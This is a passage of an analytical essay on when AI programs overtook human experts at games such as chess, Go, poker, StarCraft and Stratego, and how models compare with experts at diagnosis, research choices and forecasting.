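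Each model wrote five bots in separate attempts. Each bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which were competitive bots that people had written. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

The models that practised most against strong opponents generally did best. GPT-6 Astra played strong opponents early in the hour, while it was still losing, whereas some weaker models rarely or never did. The one-hour limit, which the human programmers did not have, means the results are little evidence of what a model could write in a week. McPheeters also notes that real tournaments between bots are considerably harder, because these games used only three maps and a single race, Protoss. None of the bots played against people.

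There is less evidence about poker programs. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write bots for six-player poker and entered the bots in a tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots won. But the bots played only each other, so the tournament doesn't show whether any of them could challenge a good human player or a program like Pluribus.

### Unfamiliar games

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess and poker. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well they play without that advantage. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, human testers could solve every one, while the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World.

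Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The scores differ because the model can remember more with the adapter. On the standard setup, it can write notes and keep them throughout a game, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The adapter also preserves that hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of repeating it. The whole test cost $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 on the standard setup.

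The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models because the adapter is specific to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra can score 99.9% when it keeps its earlier reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI reasonably describes this as effectively reaching human parity. The comparison is with a typical tester, not the best players, so it isn't evidence that the model is superhuman.

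Longer games are still difficult. In Slay the Spire, a single player fights through a tower while building a deck of cards. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, November 2026) reported that the best models won more than 90% of games on the easiest setting but at most 20% on the hardest. Months earlier, models could barely win at all.

Epoch AI also tested whether models get better at a game by playing it repeatedly. It gave them the rules of Earthborne Rangers, a complex card game that takes people two to four hours to play, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 attempts, and all scored far below an expert human's 20 out of 21. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may learn more from practice.

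## The dates compared: how long machines took to pass human experts, and why

Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to beating every human player. In Stratego, the program that beat the best human player came only about three years after the first expert program. The table gives the main dates for nine games. "Expert level" marks when a program was first competitive with masters or professionals without being given a handicap. A dash means there is too little evidence to give a year.

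| Game | First program | Beginner level | Expert level | First match win over the best humans | Clearly superhuman | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | About 1956 | 1990 | 1994 (by forfeit) | By 1996 | No |
| Backgammon | By 1979 | – | 1991 | 1979 (with lucky dice) | – | No, but dice |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 1988 | 1997 | 2005–2007 | No |
| Othello | – | – | – | 1997 | 1997 | No |
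| Go | 1968 | Before 1987 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | No |
| Limit hold'em, two players | 1983 | Before 1997 | 2007 | 2008 | 2015 | Yes |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | 1983 | – | 2015 | 2017 | 2017 | Yes |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018–2019 | Disputed | Not shown | Yes |
| Stratego | By 2007 | – | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 | Yes |

In Othello, players flip each other's discs on an 8-by-8 board. *Learning to Play* gives 1997 as the date for Othello because Logistello, a program by Michael Buro, beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 that year. The first poker date comes from Orac, a program by Michael Caro that mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists Probe, which won a computer championship in 2007, so the first Stratego program dates from 2007 or earlier.

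### How far the crossing times depend on definitions

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman at chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), more than 30 years at Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), and about 38 years at checkers (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020).

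The chess figure of 49 years runs from 1957 to 2006. The start date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which puts a 1957 program at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level, but gives no source for the number. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The end date is the year the program Rybka was rated 2,902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. A lead of 51 points implies an expected score of 57%, but the two ratings came from different pools of players, so they are only loosely comparable. The date does agree with the match results of 2005 to 2007. Ending with Deep Blue's win instead gives 40 years, and starting in 1950 gives 56.

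The start date for Go is uncertain because early Go programs did not play in human tournaments. Grace relies on informed guesses that they had passed beginners by 1987. The first program dates from 1968, so Go programs took between 30 and 49 years to progress from beginner level to passing human experts in 2017. Go may therefore have taken as long as chess, even though the estimates are "over 30" years for Go and "about 49" for chess.

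Grace also had to infer the end date, because three wins over Ke Jie are too few to show that AlphaGo was the better player. A later version won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke. Grace reasons that the later version would have been the favourite against Ke if the earlier one had more than an 11% chance of beating him. This assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another, which the attacks on KataGo show isn't always true. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins are more direct evidence for the same year.

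The checkers figure runs from a television demonstration of Samuel's program in February 1956 to Chinook's six draws against Tinsley in 1994. The evidence for how well Samuel's program played in 1956 includes a report that IBM's share price rose. AI Impacts gives 1961 as the latest date for beginner level, which would shorten the period to 33 years, and warns that its data are somewhat unreliable.

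Comparisons with newer games are harder still. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent study prompted by AI Impacts' question, counts 18 years for limit hold'em, from the program Loki in 1997 to Cepheus in 2015. But Loki was already better than the average player, so the count leaves out early progress. It also runs until Cepheus reached a near-perfect strategy, whereas stopping at Polaris's win in 2008 would give 11 years. For StarCraft, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) counts about 21 years to a "high professional" level, but the table in Korzekwa's version of the same estimate calls the end point superhuman.

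The estimates support the rough claim that machines took several decades to cross the human range in checkers, chess and Go, but they are too imprecise to rank the three games by how long each took.

### The long climb and the last step

The last step, from expert level to beating the best humans, was often much shorter. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. In limit hold'em, Polaris lost narrowly to two professionals in 2007 and won the following year. Libratus won its match less than two years after Claudico lost, and Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer about three years after DeepNash reached expert level.

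One reason is that experts are close together in playing strength. In chess, according to *Learning to Play*, a beginner rates about 800 and a professional about 2,400. The highest human rating ever is 2,882, so more than three-quarters of the range from beginner to champion is below professional level. A program that improves steadily will spend most of its time in that lower range, mostly unnoticed, and then pass the champions quite suddenly.

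Programs for Go and no-limit poker improved suddenly when their developers found better methods. AlphaGo had networks that no earlier Go program had, and Libratus could safely re-solve the rest of a hand, which Claudico could not. Chess programs improved gradually with faster hardware and better search. They needed nine years to get from a first tournament win over a grandmaster to Deep Blue's match, and about 18 years from that first win to become clearly superhuman.

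These short intervals also leave out the unfinished cases, which makes the last step look quick. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, but seven years later no program has beaten a champion of the game in a long match under agreed limits on speed. Suphx reached the elite at mahjong without playing a match against the best players.

### How strong the match results are

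This table applies the binomial test to seven matches, leaving out draws and counting lopsided results in either direction:

| Match | Program's wins and losses | Chance between equal players |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 2–1 | 100% |
| Logistello against Murakami, 1997 | 6–0 | 3% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 38% |
| AlphaGo Master online, 2016–2017 | 60–0 | Practically zero |
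| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa, 2018 | 10–0 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Five against OG, 2019 | 2–0 | 50% |
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer, 2025 | 15–1 | 0.05% |

Deep Blue's figure is 100% because three decisive games can't end any closer than 2–1. By this test, its win is therefore no evidence that it was the stronger player. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee is only slightly better evidence. Even 5–0 would not have been statistically significant, because equal players produce a clean sweep of five games about 6% of the time. The shortest sweep that would be significant is 6–0, which was Logistello's score.

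A longer match is much more informative. If a program's true win rate against a champion is 80% of decisive games, it needs about 20 such games to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Sokota and colleagues chose a 20-game series partly because luck matters more in Stratego than in chess. They report a probability half that in the table because they counted only results in the program's favour.

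Later results from Hydra, Deep Fritz and Rybka showed that chess programs had passed the best humans by about 2006, and Master's online games showed the same for Go by early 2017. These results don't prove that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov in 1997 or that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee in March 2016. But programs were improving so much faster than people that the date when machines overtook humans is uncertain by less than a decade in chess and less than a year in Go.

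The test only shows whether luck could explain a result. AlphaStar's 10–0 record passes easily, but the dispute over the program's speed and view of the map remains. KataGo would pass against almost anyone who plays normal Go, but it would still lose to an amateur who knows its blind spot.

### What explains the order

**The size of the game** is the obvious possible explanation for the order of the dates. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible positions at about 10¹⁸ for checkers, 10²⁸ for Othello, 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, and programs passed the best humans in roughly that order. Limit hold'em is an exception. It has slightly fewer than 10¹⁸ states, no more than checkers, but programs beat professionals at it more than a decade after they passed the best humans at checkers. StarCraft is an exception in the other direction. It has an estimated 10¹⁶⁸⁵ states, far more than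 any other game in the table, but a program reached expert level in it before one did in Stratego.

Hidden information explains why machines beat experts at limit hold'em later than the game's size would suggest, and why they beat experts at poker before Stratego, where far more is hidden. But it can't explain why Go came after poker. Nothing is hidden on a Go board, yet Polaris beat professionals at poker eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee.

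Most of these programs probably needed a fast simulator with a clear score, since self-play depends on one. But this does little to explain the order in which programs passed human experts, because every game in the table has exact rules and a definite result. Go has simpler rules than chess, and a computer can play out and score a game of Go in a fraction of a second, but Go programs passed the best humans about ten years after chess programs did.

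Computing power is a better explanation, particularly in chess. Deep Blue's designers built their machine around speed, and it worked. But even in chess, software soon mattered more. When Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, it examined about 8 million positions a second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average, but it looked 17 or 18 plies ahead, while Deep Blue's full-width search reached about 12. The explanation fails most clearly in Stratego, where DeepNash cost roughly 500 times as much to train as Ataraxos but was the weaker program.

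AI researchers disagree about how much computing has mattered. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them to imagine the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. On average, respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held AI back most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms least, but they gave all five inputs substantial weight. The question covered AI in general, and suspiciously many answers were 0% or 100%, which suggests some people misread it.

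**Researcher effort** explains some of the delays. Few people worked on Stratego before DeepMind did, and the programs that its program DeepNash beat included entries from a 2012 student competition in Australia. After 1997, many researchers moved from chess to Go. But effort doesn't explain the results in Othello or Stratego. One person's Othello program beat the world champion three months after IBM's team beat Kasparov at chess. According to Sokota and colleagues, dozens of researchers in industry had worked on Stratego for years before their own team of six succeeded.

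The order in which machines passed human experts best fits the dates when someone found a workable way to judge a position or strategy in each kind of game. Counting pieces gives a useful score in checkers and chess, so programs could rely on search for the rest of their play. Go had no such rule of thumb, and programs caught up only after deep networks learned to judge the board. Poker needed a method for computing balanced strategies, and Polaris won the year after the paper on counterfactual regret minimization appeared. This explanation fits chess poorly, because programmers had the essentials of their method by the 1970s and then spent two decades waiting for hardware and refining the details. It also relies on hindsight, since the surest sign that a game lacked a good method is that programs were still losing at it.

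Nine games are too few to separate these explanations statistically. The games aren't independent either, because researchers carried methods from one to the next. AlphaGo's combination of learning and search influenced the poker programs, and Ataraxos drew on both.

### Which games get into the table

Researchers chose these games deliberately. *Learning to Play* says that good performance is easier to achieve in games than in most real tasks, and that games offer an undisputed way to measure progress. These are sound reasons to study games, but they also mean that the results will overstate how quickly machines master tasks in general. Jonathan Schaeffer started work on Chinook because he believed that the technology to reach world championship level already existed, and a project chosen that way is likely to succeed within a few years.

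Teams also choose when to hold the match. A company that pays for a hall, a prize and a champion usually waits until its program has a good chance of winning. It can also stop after a win, as IBM did with Deep Blue and DeepMind did with AlphaGo. The public therefore sees more of the first victories than of the years of defeats before them.

Machines have not quickly overtaken humans at every game with simple rules. In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. Researchers have long held an annual contest for programs that play it, but Levermore (2023) judged that by February 2023 no program had yet played new levels better than the best humans. This failure is far less well known than AlphaGo's success.

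Leaving out games in which machines haven't yet passed human experts also makes the average crossing time too low. If machines take 40 years to pass experts at one game and still haven't passed them after 60 years at another, the average without the second game is 40 years, but the average for both would be more than 50. Any average of AI Impacts' crossing times has this problem.

### Forecasts and what happened

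In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. The exception did become relevant in checkers, where the federations tried to bar the program Chinook from the title. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange about the source of the prediction, Simon calls it and three others "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says he would make them again. His claim of success is hard to accept, since the chess prediction was wrong by a factor of four.

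*ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Deep Blue's victory, attributes the early optimism to underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it would be to model. This can only be part of the explanation, because Deep Blue won without modelling human thought. The forecasters had also underestimated how much computing a machine would need to win without such a model.

The next well-known forecast was closer. In 1968 the computer scientist John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, a Scottish chess master, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. They bet £500 on it, according to Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*. Levy won the bet in August 1978. He beat another program, Cray Blitz, in 1984, but lost 0–4 to Deep Thought in 1989, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. It had taken 21 years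 instead of ten, and Levy was well below the level of a world champion. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that even in 1984, experts at a computing conference were split over whether a machine would ever beat the best human player.

Forecasts about Go erred in the other direction, putting the machine's win too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". It took 19 years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search, guessed that a program would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee about two years later.

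Coulom's guess was reasonable on the evidence he had. Programs had been stuck about four stones behind the top professionals since 2012, and nothing in that record pointed to a sudden jump. Feng-hsiung Hsu had also suggested about ten years, but in 2007, so his date was almost exactly right. However, he wrongly expected the winning program to use alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue had, and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part.

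The best test of expert forecasts is a survey from 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, put questions to 352 machine-learning researchers, who estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Each milestone went to a random group of at least 24 people. These are the times by which they gave an even chance of success in games:

- Playing new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans: 3 years
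- Playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker: 3.6 years
- Beating the best StarCraft II players at least half the time: 6 years
- Outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games: 8.8 years
- Beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played: 17.6 years

The poker forecast was about right, if Pluribus's 2019 results count as a substitute for winning the actual tournament. The forecasts for Angry Birds and StarCraft were too early. The Atari milestone was reached ahead of time according to *atari early*, a post by one of the survey's organisers, but Levermore still counted it as unmet in 2023. The Go forecast runs to about 2034. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, while the survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 in his career.

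Levermore scored the experts' median forecasts on all 32 milestones. By his count, ten had happened by early 2023, when the experts would have expected about nine. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.21. Lower is better, so the experts did somewhat better than someone answering 50% to everything, who would score 0.25.

The survey's respondents did worse at forecasting games. They gave four game milestones at least an even chance of being reached in the period Levermore examined, but he counts only poker as a success. AI advanced faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games. One possible reason is that the leading laboratories lost interest in games. DeepMind declared its StarCraft project complete in 2019, and an unmet milestone will look like a technical failure even if nobody is pursuing it. The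 survey asked what would be feasible if a well-funded laboratory tried, which is much harder to check than what anyone has done.

### What training has cost

The number of practice games is a rough measure of how training grew. TD-Gammon trained on about 300,000 games in 1991, AlphaGo Zero on 4.9 million before it beat the version that had played Lee, and DeepNash on about 5.5 billion. The number then fell to 163 million for Ataraxos. Different games take different amounts of computation to play, so efficiency is easier to judge by comparing programs that play the same game.

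In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues estimate that their main training run cost about one five-hundredth as much as DeepNash's and used about a thirtieth as many games, which implies that each game cost about one-seventeenth as much. Better learning therefore accounts for the larger part of the saving, and a faster simulator, newer chips and other improvements account for the rest. The exact split is uncertain because DeepNash's cost is an estimate.

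The computation used for poker fell similarly. Cepheus took about 7.9 million processor-core hours to solve limit hold'em, and Libratus took 15 million to prepare for its 2017 match. Two years later, Pluribus took 12,400 to prepare for a six-player game, less than a thousandth of Libratus's total. Part of the difference is that Pluribus started with a coarser strategy and relied more on search during play. It also had no guarantee of being hard to exploit, which Cepheus was designed to provide.

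The cheaper programs also drew on knowledge from earlier, more expensive projects, so an $8,000 training run doesn't mean that anyone could have built Ataraxos for $8,000. But cheap training lets small teams try games that no large company would bother with. Straka and colleagues built their Generals.io program in a week with four chips. For games like that one, when machines pass the best humans may now depend mainly on when somebody tries.

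## 1954 to 2026: Expert judgement outside games

A chess player usually notices a blunder within a few moves, but a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never find out, because the patient may recover anyway or go to another hospital. Judgement here means deciding without agreed rules, quick feedback or a clear score, as the doctor has to. People also use the word for anything that seems to need intuition, but seeming to need intuition has been a poor guide to what machines can do. Bluffing, for example, seemed to depend on reading people until poker programs showed that a player can calculate how often to bluff.

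### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions in seconds. Despite their opposite views of experts, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers now broadly agree that expertise exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

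Here is how the two conditions apply to four kinds of decision:

| Decision | Is the environment regular? | Can experts learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, the rules never change | Yes, from thousands of games with clear results |
| Poker | Yes, but luck hides the pattern | Slowly |
| Diagnosis | Partly, since many diseases share symptoms | Only if they find out what was wrong |
| Long-range political forecasting | Hardly | Hardly, since each result takes years and few situations repeat |

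The odds in poker never change, but a player needs hundreds of thousands of hands to confirm a modest edge, so a player with a bad habit can win by luck for years. That may be why professionals used such a narrow range of bet sizes before they played Libratus. Among forecasters, someone who predicts inflation every month gets far more practice than someone who predicts wars.

The conditions determine how good people can become at a task, and so how well a machine must perform to beat them. Chess meets both conditions, and the best players stayed ahead of computers until about 2006. Simple arithmetic outperformed experts decades earlier in fields where they had little chance to learn.

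### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, such as whether a student would do well in training or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts. The first program that could play a full game of chess appeared three years later.

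Some of these formulas were very simple. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a rule that used five scores from a personality questionnaire to tell psychosis from neurosis, the term then used for milder disorders. The rule adds three of the scores, subtracts the other two, and predicts psychosis if the result is 45 or more. Goldberg compared its predictions with those of 29 clinical psychologists and trainees, using questionnaires from 861 patients. The rule was right 70% of the time. The psychologists and trainees averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

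In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons of expert judgement with formulas in medicine and psychology. The experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the other 128 split almost evenly between clear wins for the formula and rough ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. One likely reason is that a formula gives the same evidence the same weight every time, while a vivid detail can sway an interviewer.

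Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that the professor broke a leg this morning, you should ignore the formula. The experts in these studies could take such exceptions into account, yet they seldom did better than the formulas overall, which suggests that they saw exceptions where there were none.

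*Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), by the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues, reports a test of a diagnostic program on 304 patients at a hospital in Leeds. The program calculated the most likely disease from how often each disease had caused each symptom in earlier cases. It was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who had seen each patient.

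So machines passed experts at some kinds of judgement long before they did at chess. But people had chosen what to measure, and each formula depended on researchers collecting records of past cases with known outcomes, which were in effect the feedback that the experts had lacked.

### Watson wins a quiz and fails in cancer care

After Deep Blue, IBM looked for another public contest and chose Jeopardy!, an American television quiz with clues on almost any subject, many of them involving puns. Three contestants compete to press a buzzer first. A right answer earns the value of the clue, and a wrong one costs the same amount. IBM's program, Watson, worked in four steps:

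1. It analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it needed, such as a person or a city.
2. It searched a stored collection of about 200 million pages, without using the internet, and listed possible answers.
3. More than a hundred small scoring programs assessed the evidence for each answer.
4. A formula trained on old clues combined these scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right.

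Watson pressed the buzzer only if its best answer was likely enough. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the clue is worth v dollars, answering earns an average of

v(2p − 1)

A contestant with an 80% chance of answering a $1,000 clue correctly gains $600 on average by answering. Below 50%, answering loses money on average, although a contestant who is far behind may have to take the risk.

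In February 2011 Watson played two games of Jeopardy! against Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

The main objection concerned the buzzer. Contestants may press only after the host has finished reading, when a light comes on, and anyone who presses too early has to wait a quarter of a second. Watson received an electronic signal when the light came on and could press about a hundredth of a second later. People take about a quarter of a second to react to a light, so Jennings and Rutter had to guess when it would come on. They probably knew many of the answers Watson gave, so the scores exaggerate its advantage in knowledge. But Watson's speed helped only when it had the right answer, which it had to find in about three seconds.

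IBM then tried to sell the technology to hospitals. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. Another product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained it largely on hypothetical patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM agreed to sell most of its health-data business in 2022.

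Watson for Oncology's recommendations matched those of specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in India, but in only about half of colon cancer cases at one in South Korea. Neither figure shows whether patients would have done better by following Watson's advice.

For Jeopardy!, IBM had a huge archive of old clues, each with one correct answer. Cancer care has no such archive, because the best treatment may be clear only years later, if ever, and practice differs between countries. Poor management also contributed to the failure in Houston, where the hospital switched to a records system that was incompatible with the project.

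Watson's failure supports the view that success at games is a poor guide to success in professional work. On this view, programs beat champions because their developers had a simulator and a clear score, and most professional work has neither. The opposing view is that language models can now supply both. One model can play a patient or a customer and another can grade the result, so a program can practise tasks whose rules nobody could have written down. Cicero had already learned to negotiate from messages written by people, though the rules of Diplomacy still determined who won.

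### Diagnosis with a simulated patient

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, using a language model in place of a simulator. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, which turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. MAI-DxO or a doctor starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to name a disease. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what the system or doctor asks for. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one.

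MAI-DxO has a language model simulate a panel of specialists who debate what to do next (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). In the 2025 version of the study, this raised the accuracy of ready-made models by an average of 11 percentage points.

*Science* published the final results in October 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. The 2025 study had reported a fourfold advantage over experienced doctors. The final ratio is close to that, at 3.8, when doctors work without references, but it falls to 2.3 when they use them, as they normally do.

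Even that comparison gives the machine an advantage, because the journal publishes such cases for being unusual, and each doctor was a generalist working alone who in practice would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The result on more typical emergency cases, 80% against 47%, is more relevant to everyday medicine. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO still got 81% of the difficult cases right, so the system did not succeed just by ordering every test.

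All the patients were simulated, and nobody measured whether anyone's health improved. The doctors also had to exchange text with a computer, so they lost much of what they learn from seeing a patient. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will have real patients talk to MAI-DxO and compare its assessments with doctors'.

Another study, closer to normal practice, gave an OpenAI model the records of 76 real emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for a doctor. The difference is only nine patients, so luck could explain some of it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that the model gave second opinions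 from written records and did not make decisions as events unfolded.

Diagnosis also involves listing the diseases a patient might have. This list matters most early on, when a doctor has to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 language models on 29 standard cases. All of the models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible alternatives.

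The Microsoft study is good evidence that a language model can replace a hand-written simulator well enough to run a demanding test. It is weaker evidence that one can replace the score, because doctors had already established the diagnosis in each case.

### Choosing which experiment to run

AI research allows a more controlled test of judgement, because a computer can measure how well each idea worked. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Participants only described experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding program ran everyone's experiments, so nobody gained from being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

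The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing a model and that expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because results varied greatly between problems, but even its lower end puts the model ahead. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

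The models in this test received a reliable score after each experiment, which Watson lacked in cancer care. Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score on four of the problems. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people under equal conditions. Still, both models lost about half their efficiency, as one would expect if a clear score accounts for much of their success.

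Without the real score, both models made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and the results often predicted its real score poorly. Opus 5.0 therefore built better substitutes, but losing the real score still lowered its performance by about the same proportion as Opus 4.5's.

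The experts kept some advantages. The best of them first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Neither the experts' entries nor the 540 model entries that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The test supplied the problems, so it did not measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

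### Forecasting world events

Forecasters can't find out whether they were right about next year's election until it happens, so they get less practice than researchers who can run another experiment. Machines are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

Machines were clearly behind human experts at forecasting until recently. On the forecasting site Metaculus, bots trailed professional forecasters in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The gap was statistically significant in three of those quarters and largest in the last one. Papers that had already claimed language models beat superforecasters used questions about past events, where information about the outcome can leak into a model's training data or search results.

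ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI explains that some of its questions come from prediction markets, while a program generates others from databases covering subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind ForecastBench, announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

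*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this because the superforecasters took part only once, in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that newer models answer. The company has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that the estimate grows less reliable with time. "Statistically indistinguishable" also means only that the test found no clear difference, as with the supposed tie between Claudico and the poker professionals.

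Prediction markets provide another standard. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is itself a forecast, so anyone can do fairly well by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, though an AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest. Without the correction, a 5% threshold would let about 26 of the 527 through by luck. These results support a modest kind of parity, in which neither the best machine nor the best people have shown that they know more than the market.

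The questions with known answers are also easier to learn from. Only a fraction of the questions have been settled so far, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most of these cover short periods or come from databases, so they are more like forecasting monthly inflation than predicting a war. The evidence suggests that language models have roughly caught up with human forecasters on short-range questions, without a simulator of world politics. There is hardly any evidence of how well machines make long-range political forecasts, which people make poorly.

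### Work without an answer key

Much professional work is harder to score than diagnoses or forecasts. Even TasteVal, which covers open-ended research, states the goal and measures progress towards it. A model could score well on TasteVal and still write a research report that adds nothing new or misses the main finding.

A language model could grade research reports, but models tend to favour their own output when they grade. This is a serious problem for using a learned grader in place of a missing score, because a model trained on such grades would learn to do more of what it already does. Go programs that trained only against themselves kept their blind spots in much the same way. In medicine and short-range forecasting, a biopsy or an election eventually shows whether the grader was right. A research report may never get such a check, so people may have to keep judging reports themselves.
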